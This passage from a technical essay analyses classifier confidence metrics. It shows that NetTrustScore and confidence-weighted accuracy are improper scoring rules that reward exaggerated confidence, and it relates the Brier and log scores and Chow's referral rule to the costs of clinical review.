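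Perfectly calibrated classifiers can show the same pattern. The calibrated classifier from the first section gave 500 answers at 0.6 and 500 at 0.9, and its errors had a mean confidence of 0.66. Suppose its developers improve it, so that it now recognises more pictures well and gives only 250 answers at 0.6 and 750 at 0.9, still calibrated at both levels. Errors fall from 250 to 175, with 100 of them at 0.6 and 75 at 0.9. Their mean confidence is now

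$$\frac{100 \times 0.6 + 75 \times 0.9}{175} = 0.73$$

The improved classifier is more accurate and just as well calibrated, but its errors are more confident on average. It makes 75 errors at 0.9 confidence, up from 50, because it gives more answers at that level. Judging the two classifiers by their confidence when wrong would favour the worse one.

The last column of the table is a fairer comparison because it covers both right and wrong answers. By that measure, MobileNet-V1 was the most overconfident, by about 8 points, even though its mean confidence on errors was 5 points lower than ResNet-50's. ShuffleNet-V2 was overconfident by about 6 points. ResNet-50, which had the most confident errors, came third at about 5 points, practically the same as MobileNet-V2.

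A network that is overconfident on some groups of answers and underconfident on others can have an average gap of zero between confidence and accuracy. Opposite gaps don't cancel in the expected calibration error, so it can't be smaller than the average gap. It must therefore have been at least 5 points for ResNet-50 on these pictures, which is in line with the 5.48% that Guo and colleagues measured for a larger ResNet.

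ResNet-50's remaining errors could also have been unusual in kind. A better network may fix the errors caused by blur and poor detail but still make those in which something in the picture points strongly to the wrong label, which would also raise the average confidence of its errors. Testing this would require looking at the pictures, since the table contains only averages.

### Where trust was lowest

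The class-level results are more useful to a developer because they point to particular pictures. All four networks had very low trust scores on "screen" and "monitor", two ImageNet classes that are hard to tell apart even by name. The scores differed most on "hammer", where ResNet-50 was far ahead of the other networks. They also differed on "teapot", but all were fairly high.

ResNet-50 had the best NetTrustScore of the four, but its density for "screen" had two peaks, one at very low trust. Wong and colleagues recommend checking whether the pictures near that peak have something in common, which might reveal a fault in the network or the dataset. This seems to be good advice whatever one thinks of the score.

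Hryniowski and colleagues looked more closely at ResNet-50's answers to pictures of monitors. Its right answers clustered around the middle of the trust scale, which means the model was hesitant even when correct. Its wrong answers formed two groups. One was close to zero trust, which means the model made those errors confidently, and the other largely overlapped with the right answers. The researchers conclude that this overlap makes right and wrong answers hard to tell apart.

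An overlap in trust doesn't always support that conclusion, because a wrong answer's trust falls as its confidence rises. A right answer with a trust of 0.7 had a confidence of 0.7, but a wrong answer with the same trust had a confidence of 0.3, so a user could easily tell them apart by confidence. The two confidences coincide only at a trust of about 0.5. The overlapping peaks were near the middle of the scale, so the conclusion is probably right here. Plotting the confidences themselves would show directly whether they separate right answers from wrong ones.

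Hryniowski and colleagues used the trust matrices to pick out particular confusions. ResNet-50 was confidently wrong when it confused "street sign" with "switch", as was MobileNet-V2 with "table lamp" and "cellphone". It was much more hesitant when it confused "laptop" with "water bottle". They propose collecting more training pictures for the confident confusions and adding a second classifier for the hesitant ones. MobileNet-V2 had more hesitant confusions than ResNet-50, which they consider desirable because another system or a person can catch such errors more easily. This helps if low confidence triggers a review, but MobileNet-V2 also makes more errors, about 780 on these pictures compared with ResNet-50's 610.

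In a press account, The Next Web (2020) interpreted the trust spectrum as showing that people can trust ResNet-50 to detect teapots and school buses, but not screens and monitors. If the classes are true labels, a high value for "teapot" means that the network does well when it is shown a teapot. In practice, though, a user sees only the network's label, and so also needs to know how often something labeled "teapot" really is one, which the value doesn't measure.

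### How far the results can be trusted

The published scores come without error bars, but it is possible to work out roughly how large they would be. With 2,500 pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.756 \times 0.244}{2500}} \approx 0.009$$

or about 0.9 points. The 1.6 points between MobileNet-V1 and ShuffleNet-V2 are less than twice that, and their NetTrustScores differ by only one point, so the two could plausibly change places on another sample. The difference of less than half a point between the overconfidence of ResNet-50 and that of MobileNet-V2 is too small to rank them.

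The finding about confident errors has stronger support. ResNet-50 made about 610 errors and MobileNet-V2 about 780. If the pictures were a random sample, the difference between the two models' average confidence in their errors would have a standard error of at most 0.027, even if the confidences varied as widely as possible. The observed difference of 0.072 is more than two and a half times as large.

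The results for single classes are much less reliable. ImageNet's validation set has an average of 50 pictures per class. If the scores for one class have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 50 has a standard error of about 0.04. The four networks' coefficients for "pop bottle" ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and chance could explain much of that range. The trust matrix divides the data even more finely. With 50 classes, it would have 2,450 cells for errors. ResNet-50 made 610 errors, so most of those cells would be empty, and a cell that stands out may represent a single photograph.

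All four networks were designed between 2015 and 2018 and are a narrow sample even of that period. Hekler and colleagues found that later designs were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the pattern in the table may not hold for newer networks. Wong and colleagues used only raw softmax outputs and left other ways of computing confidence, including recalibration, for future work. They described their metrics as "by no means perfect" and hoped that others would improve on them.

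### Later uses

Researchers have used the score mainly as an additional metric alongside accuracy. Later in 2020, *Insights into Fairness through Trust* applied it to a network that predicts which credit-card customers will default.

 

In the Barcelona experiment, Bravo-Rocca and colleagues chose NetTrustScore because it is simple and quick, and needs only the confidence from the network. They tested a system that picks out suspicious answers on deliberately corrupted pictures of digits and clothing, asks a person to label 15 of the pictures, and retrains the network. Over 20 rounds, both accuracy and NetTrustScore rose more than when the person labelled randomly chosen pictures. They had to use the older comparison with similar training pictures to find the suspicious answers, because NetTrustScore requires the true label, which nobody has when a new picture arrives.

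*SolderNet* (Gunraj, Guerrier and colleagues, 2022), another study Wong took part in, trained eight networks to find defective solder joints in factory inspection. Accuracy ranged from 86.6% to 91.1% and NetTrustScore from 0.864 to 0.904. For each network, the two figures differed by no more than 0.7 points out of 100, and they ranked the networks in the same order except for a tie in accuracy and one swap between neighbours. The score therefore added very little information beyond accuracy. That would happen if the networks gave nearly all their answers with confidence close to 1, because right answers would then score almost 1 and wrong ones almost 0.

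Some medical studies rescale a network's outputs before computing its trust score. *A Trustworthy Framework for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (2022) and *Towards Trustworthy Healthcare AI* (2022), which deals with COVID-19 screening from chest X-rays, both choose the cutoff between positive and negative that works best on validation data. They then rescale the outputs so that the cutoff becomes 0.5. If the cutoff is 0.2 and the rescaling is linear, an output of 0.6 becomes a confidence of 0.75. The resulting trust scores aren't directly comparable with those of a network whose outputs weren't rescaled.

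The score is also easy to misread. *Deep Learning for Video-Based Assessment of Endotracheal Intubation Skills* (2024) describes a network that uses video to assess whether a trainee has inserted a breathing tube successfully. It reports trust scores above 0.8 for right predictions and below 0.2 for wrong ones. The paper acknowledges that these scores are far from 0.5 and asks for more data, but it also states that they are very close to 0.5 and that the network has no strong opinion when it is wrong. Under the 2020 formula, however, a score below 0.2 on wrong predictions means that the network made them with an average confidence above 0.8.

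## What the trust score rewards, and how proper scoring rules punish confident errors

A developer who compares classifiers by their trust scores will choose the one with the highest average, so the score should reward honest confidence. If a label has a 70% chance of being right, its expected trust score should be highest when the classifier states a confidence of 0.7. Wong and colleagues do not check whether their score has this property, and the derivations below show that it does not.

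### The confidence that earns the most trust

Suppose a label has probability $p$ of being right and the classifier states a confidence of $c$. With both exponents at 1, the answer scores $c$ if it is right and $1-c$ if it is wrong, so its expected trust is

$$p\,c + (1-p)(1-c) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,c$$

This is linear in $c$. If $p$ is above one half, the line slopes upward and the best confidence is 1. At $p = 0.7$, an honest confidence of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, while a confidence of 1 scores 0.70. If $p$ is below one half, the line slopes downward and the best confidence is the lowest one the classifier can state.

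The same thing happens on a whole test set. The calibrated classifier from the first section gave 500 answers at 0.6 and 500 at 0.9, for a NetTrustScore of 0.67. If its developers replaced every confidence with 1, each right answer would score 1 and each wrong one 0, so the NetTrustScore would rise to 0.75, the same as its accuracy. The labels would not change, but users would lose all the information in the confidences.

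Claiming certainty on every answer would lower ResNet-50's trust score on ImageNet from 0.776 to 0.756, presumably because many of its hesitant answers are more likely wrong than right, and low confidence earns credit on those. A classifier can raise its score by reporting a confidence of 1 wherever its label is more likely right than wrong, and the lowest possible confidence everywhere else. A physician would then see the same certainty next to a diagnosis with a 55% chance of being right as next to one with a 99% chance.

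Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates the problem with a weather forecaster whose pay equals the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Her expected pay is 0.54 if she reports these probabilities honestly, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

Her pay is an example of a scoring rule, which is any function that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Write $S(c, p)$ for the expected score of someone who states $c$ when the true probability is $p$. If higher scores are better, the rule is proper when

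$$S(p, p) \ge S(c, p) \quad \text{for all } c \text{ and } p$$

and strictly proper when the two sides are equal only if $c = p$. Under a strictly proper rule, honesty is the only way to get the best expected score.

Meteorologists knew long before 2020 that a linear score fails this test. Slides from ECMWF (2007), the European weather centre, describe linear probability error as improper in a short history of the subject. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005 technical report, 2007 journal article), Gneiting and Raftery write that a linear score for forecasts of continuous quantities such as air pressure is "not a proper scoring rule, despite its intuitive appeal". With both exponents at 1, the trust score is the linear score applied to whether the label is right.

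### Other exponents

Changing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem. In general, the expected trust is

$$E(c) = p\,c^{\alpha} + (1-p)(1-c)^{\beta}$$

If both exponents are at least 1, each term is a straight line or a curve that bends upward, so their sum is highest at one end of the range and the best confidence is still an extreme. If the classifier can state any confidence from 0 to 1, certainty gives an expected score of $p$ and zero confidence gives $1-p$, whatever the exponents. The best choice therefore still switches from zero confidence to certainty at $p = 0.5$.

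With both exponents below 1, the curve bends downward and the best confidence lies somewhere in between. For $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c^{*} = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

At $p = 0.7$ this is $0.49/0.58$, or about 0.845. The score no longer favours a claim of certainty, but it still favours exaggeration.

A short proof covers every other combination. If honesty were always best, the derivative of $E$ would have to be zero at $c = p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. After multiplying out, this condition is

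$$\alpha\,p^{\alpha} = \beta\,(1-p)^{\beta}$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the left side approaches $\alpha$ and the right side approaches 0. These limits differ when $\alpha$ is positive, so no pair of positive exponents makes the trust score proper.

Very small exponents do bring the best confidence close to the true probability of being right. With both exponents at 0.1, the best confidence for a true probability of 0.7 is about 0.72. But a wrong answer at 0.95 confidence then scores 0.74, and nearly every answer looks trustworthy. Rescaling the score to $(c^{\alpha}-1)/\alpha$ for right answers, and likewise for wrong ones, restores the differences between scores. As the exponent shrinks towards zero, the rescaled score for a right answer approaches $\ln c$, which is the log score described below.

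### Raising the penalty on errors

Wong and colleagues advise a higher $\beta$ for clinical uses so that confident errors are penalized more. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 changes the scores of wrong answers as follows.

| Confidence in the wrong answer | Trust with $\beta = 1$ | Trust with $\beta = 2$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
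| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

The reduction is $c(1-c)$, which is largest at a confidence of 0.5 and approaches zero as the confidence approaches 1. A confident error already scores almost zero, so its score can barely fall further, and most of the added penalty falls on hesitant errors. The gap between the scores of an error at 0.50 confidence and one at 0.99 therefore narrows from 0.49 to 0.25. With a very large $\beta$, practically every error scores zero, even hesitant ones.

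Although the ratio between the two errors' scores grows from 50 to 2,500, the NetTrustScore is an average, so it depends on differences rather than ratios. An error that scores 0.0001 lowers it by practically the same amount as one that scores 0.01.

A higher $\beta$ can reverse a comparison in favour of the more dangerous classifier. Suppose two classifiers each get 90 of 100 scans right. The cautious one has a confidence of 0.90 in its right answers and 0.50 in its wrong ones, while the bold one has 0.94 and 0.95. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 lowers the cautious classifier's score from 0.860 to 0.835 and the bold one's from 0.851 to 0.846, so the bold one now ranks higher, although it is slightly more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

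Increasing $\beta$ also strengthens the incentive to exaggerate confidence. At $p = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 1$, reporting honest confidence gives an expected score of 0.58 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.517 with $\beta = 2$. Reporting certainty gives 0.70 in both cases, so the advantage of exaggerating grows from 0.12 to 0.18.

### The Brier and log scores

Two scoring rules that pass the test predate the trust score by about seventy years. Gneiting and Raftery credit one to Brier in 1950 and trace the other back at least to Good in 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed such rules into a principled way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

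For a classifier that gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ to $K$ classes, where $y$ is the true class, the scores are

$$\text{Brier} = (1 - p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log} = -\ln p_y$$

Both are losses, so lower is better. The log score is the training objective from the first section.

These formulas use more of the network's output than the trust score does. The horse labelled "car" at 0.60 has a trust score of 0.40 however the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Its log score is 0.94 if "horse" got 0.39 and 4.61 if "horse" got 0.01. Its Brier score is 0.73 in the first case and 1.49 in the second, if the remaining 0.39 all went to one other class.

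To compare them directly with the trust score, we can apply the same rules to the simpler question of whether the label is right:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear loss (1 minus trust) | $1 - c$ | $c$ |
| Brier loss | $(1-c)^2$ | $c^2$ |
| Log loss | $-\ln c$ | $-\ln(1-c)$ |

In this form, the scores measure only the quality of the confidence values. A classifier that was always wrong, with confidence always near zero, would do extremely well on all three, so accuracy has to be reported alongside them.

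It takes one line to prove that the Brier loss is strictly proper. If the label has probability $p$ of being right, the expected loss at confidence $c$ is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $c$, and the first is zero only when $c = p$. At $p = 0.7$, the expected loss is 0.21 for a reported confidence of $c = 0.7$ and 0.30 for $c = 1$. The expected log loss, $-p\ln c-(1-p)\ln(1-c)$, has a derivative of zero only at $c = p$, and this is the minimum because the curve bends upward.

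The Brier loss is closely related to the trust score. With both exponents at 1, an answer given with honest confidence $p$ has an expected trust of $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals $1 - 2p(1-p)$, and an expected Brier loss of $p(1-p)$. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the NetTrustScore is therefore 1 minus twice the average Brier loss. The calibrated classifier from earlier has an average Brier loss of 0.165, which gives a NetTrustScore of $1 - 2 \times 0.165 = 0.67$. This relation no longer holds when the confidences are distorted. If the developers claim certainty for every answer, the NetTrustScore improves from 0.67 to 0.75, but the Brier loss worsens from 0.165 to 0.25.

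A theorem that Neyman attributes to Leonard Savage explains the connection. For any strictly convex curve, meaning one that bends upward everywhere, exactly one proper rule has that curve as an honest forecaster's expected score. The tangent to the curve at the stated confidence $c$ determines the rule. Its height at 1 is the score for a right answer, and its height at 0 is the score for a wrong one. For the curve $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, these scores are $1 - 2(1-c)^2$ and $1 - 2c^2$. A developer who likes the scale of the trust score could use this version, which gives a calibrated classifier the same average score but penalizes exaggerated confidence.

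### How much each kind of answer loses

The table below gives the losses for the four kinds of answer, taking 0.95 as confident and 0.55 as hesitant.

| Answer | Linear | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right (0.95) | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Hesitant and right (0.55) | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.60 |
| Hesitant and wrong (0.55) | 0.55 | 0.3025 | 0.80 |
| Confident and wrong (0.95) | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 3.00 |

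The penalty for a confident error is about twice that for a hesitant correct answer under the linear loss, about 4.5 times under the Brier loss and 5 times under the log loss. Proper scores therefore already penalise confident errors considerably more, without an extra setting such as $\beta$. They also separate confident errors from hesitant ones more clearly. The penalty for a confident error is 1.7 times that for a hesitant error under the linear loss, 3 times under Brier and nearly 4 times under log.

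These ratios depend on the confidences chosen. All three losses are symmetrical, so a right answer at 0.05 confidence receives the same loss as a wrong one at 0.95. With a thousand classes, a right answer can have a confidence that low, but its loss would be large because the classifier gave a correct label almost no chance.

The heavier penalty follows from propriety. Consider a calibrated classifier's answers at 0.95, of which 19 are right for every one that is wrong. If the developers nudge the confidence up slightly, the 19 right answers improve and the wrong one gets worse. The nudge brings no advantage only if the wrong answer gets worse 19 times as fast as each right answer improves. At any confidence $c$, the required ratio is

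$$\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Every strictly proper score with smooth curves has this ratio, including the Brier and log losses. It is 1.2 at 0.55, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99, so near certainty the penalty for extra confidence in a wrong answer must be much larger than the reward for extra confidence in a right one. For the linear loss the ratio is 1 everywhere, which is why the 19 right answers always outweigh the wrong one. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ the ratio is $2(1-c)$, which falls as confidence rises and is only 0.1 at 0.95, where it should be 19.

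### The cost of a single mistake under the log score

The Brier loss for one answer is at most 1 in the right-or-wrong form and 2 in the full form, but the log loss has no upper limit. A wrong answer has a log loss of 4.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and 9.2 at 0.9999. At a confidence of exactly 1 the loss is infinite, so a single such error makes the average for the whole test infinite.

Neyman considers the log score sensible when it matters whether a probability is very low or extremely low. A clinic might care whether a classifier gave a missed cancer a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The Brier loss is nearly the same in both cases, 0.980 and 0.9998, while the log loss is twice as large in the second.

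But this sensitivity also means that a wrong label in the test set can distort the score. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.99, with an average log loss of 0.056. Someone then adds a picture of a cat mislabelled "dog", and the classifier correctly answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.999999. The test counts this as an error with a log loss of 13.8, which raises the average by about a quarter. The average Brier loss also rises, by about a tenth, but it could hardly rise further, whereas the log loss would keep growing with the classifier's confidence.

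Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, raises a similar complaint about the log score. He was designing an app in which people practise estimating how likely their answers are to be right. He worried that a beginner who was certain and wrong might never recover from the penalty, and might become too timid to state a high confidence. Classifiers don't become timid, but his point that one or two terrible answers can dominate a comparison between forecasters applies to them too.

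Developers can limit the penalty for confident errors by capping the confidence, for example at 0.99, before computing the log score. The largest possible penalty is then about 4.6. But the score no longer distinguishes between confidences above the cap, where the most dangerous errors are.

### Whether a classifier needs an incentive to be honest

Defenders of the trust score can argue that the possibility of gaming it is harmless if nobody does so. The forecaster in Neyman's example knows how her pay is calculated and can lie to increase it, but a trained network computes its softmax outputs in the same way whichever metric its developers apply afterwards.

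People choose and adjust networks by their scores. Wong and colleagues recommend NetTrustScore for quickly identifying candidates for deployment, and they hope such metrics will help regulators certify systems. A developer who tries ten versions of a network and keeps the one with the highest NetTrustScore may unintentionally select for exaggerated confidence. Adjusting a setting that controls how extreme all the confidences are, and keeping the value with the best score, has a similar effect.

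Gneiting and Raftery show what this kind of tuning can do to real forecasts. They used 16,015 records of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each with five computer forecasts made 48 hours ahead. The typical spread of the five forecasts was 2.13 millibars, but their average typically missed the true pressure by 3.30 millibars, about 1.55 times as much. The forecasts were overconfident because they agreed too closely, and a sensible correction would widen the spread.

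The researchers described each forecast with a bell-shaped curve whose width was the spread of the five forecasts multiplied by a factor $r$. They then looked for the value of $r$ that gave the best average score under each of several rules.

| Scoring rule | Proper? | Best value of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous ranked probability score | Yes | 1.62 |
| Spherical score | Yes | 1.84 |
| Quadratic score | Yes | 2.18 |
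| Log score | Yes | 2.41 |
| Linear score | No | 0.05 |
| Probability score | No | 0.02 |

All four proper rules widened the forecasts by different amounts, and the log score, which penalises surprises most heavily, widened them the most. The linear score shrank the forecasts to a twentieth of their width, although they were already too narrow. Tuning by this improper score would have made them much more overconfident. The trust score uses a single probability instead of a curve, so the size of the effect may differ, but the direction is the same for answers that are more likely right than wrong.

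The other defence is that the trust score is simple, as Wong and colleagues intended. Greenberg's users found it confusing to gain points for a wrong answer or lose them for a right one, and he accepts that designers may sometimes have to give up propriety to make a score usable. But the trust score also gives points for wrong answers, up to almost 1 for a very hesitant one.

Greenberg also found a way to keep both properties. His method takes a proper score, subtracts what a random guess would have earned with the same outcome, and rescales the result so that the best answer gets a fixed number of points. The subtracted amount depends only on whether the answer was right, so it can't change which confidence is best. The following results apply the method to the log score, with a confidence of 0.5 scoring zero, confidence capped at 0.99, and a maximum of 10 points.

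| Confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.4 | −33.7 |
| 0.99 | 10 | −57.3 |

On this scale, scores are never negative for right answers or positive for wrong ones. A user can understand it without knowing what a logarithm is, so a proper score can also be easy to explain. Even the plain Brier loss takes only one more step to compute than the trust score, squaring a number.

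The case against the trust score is weaker when developers only report it. If all the candidate classifiers are well calibrated, it ranks them exactly as the right-or-wrong Brier loss does. The trust score is riskiest when developers use it to choose between versions of a classifier that differ mainly in how extreme their confidences are.

### Confidence-weighted accuracy

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose another simple measure that combines confidence with correctness. Confidence-weighted accuracy is the share of a classifier's total confidence that went to right answers:

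$$\text{cwA} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\text{right}} c_i}{\sum_{i} c_i}$$

The calibrated classifier's confidence totals 750 over its 1,000 answers. Its right answers contribute $300 \times 0.6 + 450 \times 0.9 = 585$, so its cwA is 0.78. If a classifier gives every answer the same confidence, its cwA equals its accuracy. Reporting full confidence on every answer therefore can't raise cwA above accuracy, and in this respect cwA improves on the trust score.

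It still fails the test of honesty. Slightly raising the confidence of one answer increases the expected cwA if that answer's chance of being right is higher than the current cwA, and decreases it if the chance is lower. The calibrated classifier has a cwA of 0.78, so its developers could raise this score by lowering the confidence of the answers at 0.6. If they lowered it almost to zero, the cwA would rise to nearly 0.90, but the classifier would show users almost no confidence in 500 answers that are still right 60% of the time.

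Confidence-weighted accuracy also ignores the overall level of confidence. Halving all of a classifier's confidences halves both sums and leaves the score unchanged. A badly overconfident classifier and a badly underconfident one can therefore have the same score if their confidences are in the same proportions.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not capture the risk of overconfidence, and pair it with another, the calibrated size ratio. This sums $1/(1-c)$ over the wrong answers, where $c$ is the confidence, and divides by the number of all answers. A perfectly calibrated classifier has a ratio of 1, and a value well above 1 suggests overconfidence. An error at 0.95 adds 20 to the sum, compared with 2.2 for an error at 0.55. Hesitant correct answers add nothing. The overconfident classifier from the first section, with 240 errors at 0.6 and 60 at 0.9, has a ratio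 of 1.2.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested both on 15 datasets, including CIFAR-10, with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees instead of using a neural network. They compared the raw confidences with confidences recalibrated in two ways. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve to held-out answers, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function.

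| Confidences | Average cwA | Datasets with strong evidence of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.876 | 2 of 15 |
| Platt scaling | 0.879 | 0 of 15 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.884 | 10 of 15 |

"Strong evidence" here means a size ratio more than three standard deviations above 1. Isotonic regression had the best cwA but by far the most overconfident results. It fits a step function, and if every held-out answer on the top step is right, it assigns that step a confidence of exactly 1, so any later error there is made with complete certainty. The versions differed by less than one point in cwA, but a developer who chose by cwA alone would have picked the one most likely to make errors with complete certainty.

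## Fitting the penalty to the cost of a mistake

In the earlier comparison, the Brier and log scores penalized a confident error four or five times as heavily as a hesitant correct answer. Those ratios come from the formulas, so they are the same for an app that sorts holiday photographs as for one that screens for cancer. To find the right ratio for a particular use, developers have to ask what people do with the answers and how much each outcome harms them.

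### When to refer an answer

Suppose a clinic can either accept a classifier's answer or send the picture to a physician. An error that nobody notices costs 1, in whatever unit the clinic chooses, and a review costs $d$. Assume for now that the physician always finds the right label. If the classifier's label has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $1-p$ on average, while a review always costs $d$. The clinic should therefore accept the label when

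$$p > 1 - d$$

and refer the picture otherwise. Chow published this rule in 1970. If a review costs a tenth as much as an unnoticed error, $d$ is 0.1 and the clinic should accept only answers with a confidence above 0.9, provided the confidences are calibrated. The four invented pictures from the first section then have these costs:

| Picture and answer | Confidence | Clinic's decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
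| Sharp airplane, right | 0.98 | Accept | 0 |
| Cluttered desk, right | 0.50 | Refer | 0.1 |
| Blurred ship called "airplane", wrong | 0.45 | Refer | 0.1 |
| Horse on a highway called "car", wrong | 0.97 | Accept | 1 |

The confident error costs ten times as much as the hesitant correct answer. In general the ratio is $1/d$, so it grows as reviews get cheaper. The classifier's answers for the desk and the ship cost the same, although one was right and the other wrong, because the physician looks at both pictures and labels them correctly.

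The rule also sets a threshold between "confident" and "hesitant", which the softmax output alone can't do. An answer at 0.85 is hesitant for this clinic, but it would be confident for one where a review costs 0.3. The threshold can also vary from picture to picture. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which each case has its own review cost, which would suit a clinic that has to call some patients back for a second scan.

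For the calibrated classifier from the first section, with 500 answers at 0.6 and 500 at 0.9, the rule's savings depend on the cost of a review. If a review costs 0.2 and a mistake costs 1, the clinic refers the 500 hesitant answers at a cost of 100 and accepts the rest, 50 of which are wrong, for a total of 150. Reviewing everything would cost 200, and accepting everything would cost 250. If a review costs only 0.1, the total is 100 whether the clinic follows the rule or reviews every picture, so using the classifier saves nothing.

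Referring more answers prevents more errors, but with diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a physics paper, traces this trade-off to Chow as well. In the example, the first 500 referrals prevent 200 errors, or 0.4 each, while the other 500 would prevent only 50, or 0.1 each. The clinic should stop referring answers when the next referral would prevent fewer than $d$ errors on average.

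All of this depends on the true probability that a label is right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if that probability is known exactly, which never happens in practice. But an inexact estimate can still lead to the same decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that with a review cost of 0.2, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8.

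Overconfidence therefore does harm only when it moves answers across the threshold. The overconfident classifier from the first section was right on 88% of the answers it gave at 0.9 confidence. With a review cost of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the clinic should still accept those answers. With a review cost of 0.11, the threshold is 0.89, so the clinic accepts all 500 answers and misses 60 errors, which is worse than the total review cost of 55.

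### Reviewers who make mistakes or run out of time

If physicians also mislabel a share $e$ of the pictures they review, the expected penalty for a referral rises to $d + e$, and the clinic should accept answers with confidence above $1 - d - e$. With $d = 0.1$ and $e = 0.05$, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85.

But the pictures that confuse a classifier often confuse people too, so $e$ may be much higher on the pictures that reach the physician. The user in the second section labelled 70% of the hesitant pictures correctly, compared with the classifier's 60%. If that user reviewed the 500 referrals, the clinic would get 50 more right answers at a cost of 50 in reviewing time, so it would gain nothing by referring them.

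Reviewer errors can also justify a larger penalty for a hesitant wrong answer than for a hesitant right one. Suppose the physician sees the suggested label and tends to agree with it. She might then err on 2% of the pictures where the suggestion is right and 15% of those where it is wrong. At $d = 0.1$, the penalty would be 0.12 for the desk and 0.25 for the ship. The ship's penalty is still much smaller than that for the horse, which nobody reviews.

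A second complication is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose the clinic can review only 250 pictures, but the calibrated classifier gives 500 hesitant answers, 200 of them wrong. If the physicians review a random half, they catch 100 errors and miss 100. If the developers then improve the classifier so that it gives 100 of the hesitant right answers with justified high confidence, the physicians choose their 250 pictures at random from 400 and catch 125 errors. The 100 extra hesitant right answers therefore caused the physicians to miss 25 more errors, or 0.25 per answer, which is two and a half times the normal cost of a review.

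A hesitant correct answer thus does little harm as long as reviewers have time to spare. Once they are overloaded, checking it takes time they could have spent on a wrong answer. This is the best practical reason to penalise hesitant correct answers, and it holds whether or not people think less of a hesitant speaker.

Developers can plan for the limit. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the total cost while keeping the share of referred cases below a fixed level. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also makes the cost of a referral depend on how many cases are already waiting. That paper is about questions to a language model, but the same problem arises with a queue of scans. It also cites 2024 work by Alves and colleagues, who divide cases among several experts based on each expert's estimated errors and workload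 limit.

### From one threshold to a score

The cost table can itself serve as a scoring rule. Write $t = 1-d$ for the threshold. Every wrong answer costs at least $d$, because even the best decision is to pay for a review. Subtracting that unavoidable amount leaves the cost of having the wrong confidence:

| | Confidence below $t$ | Confidence above $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | $1-t$ | 0 |
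| Wrong answer | 0 | $t$ |

At $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 0.1 for a hesitant right answer and 0.9 for a confident wrong one. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because confidences of 0.91 and 0.99 lead to the same decision and so receive the same score. It also suits only one review cost, and a classifier may serve many clinics with different review costs.

Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, deal with both problems by averaging over thresholds. They rely on a result from 1989 by Schervish. Every proper score that charges nothing for a perfect prediction is a weighted average of threshold losses like the one above, and it is strictly proper if practically every threshold gets some weight. For $n$ patients with predicted risks $r_i$ and outcomes $Y_i$, where 1 means ill and 0 healthy, their weighted Brier score is

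$$\text{BS}_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,Y_i\int_{r_i}^{1}(1-t)\,w(t)\,dt + (1-Y_i)\int_{0}^{r_i} t\,w(t)\,dt\,\right]$$

The weights $w(t)$ add up to 1 over the range of thresholds. To score a classifier's confidence instead of a patient's risk, a developer can set $r_i$ to the confidence and $Y_i$ to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

If every threshold has the same weight, the formula gives half the ordinary Brier loss. Using the plain Brier score therefore amounts to assuming that a review is as likely to cost 0.9 as 0.1. The log score corresponds to weights proportional to $1/(t(1-t))$, which grow without limit near 0 and 1, so it penalizes a wrong answer given with 0.9999 confidence much more than one given with 0.99. These two confidence levels lead to different decisions only for users whose threshold lies between them, who would pay for a review to avoid a risk of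 less than 1 in 100.

Suppose a developer knows that reviews cost between 0.05 and 0.2 at the clinics that will use a classifier. The thresholds then lie between 0.80 and 0.95, so the developer can spread all the weight evenly over that range.

| Picture and answer | Equal weight everywhere (half Brier) | Weight only on 0.80 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp airplane, right at 0.98 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Cluttered desk, right at 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
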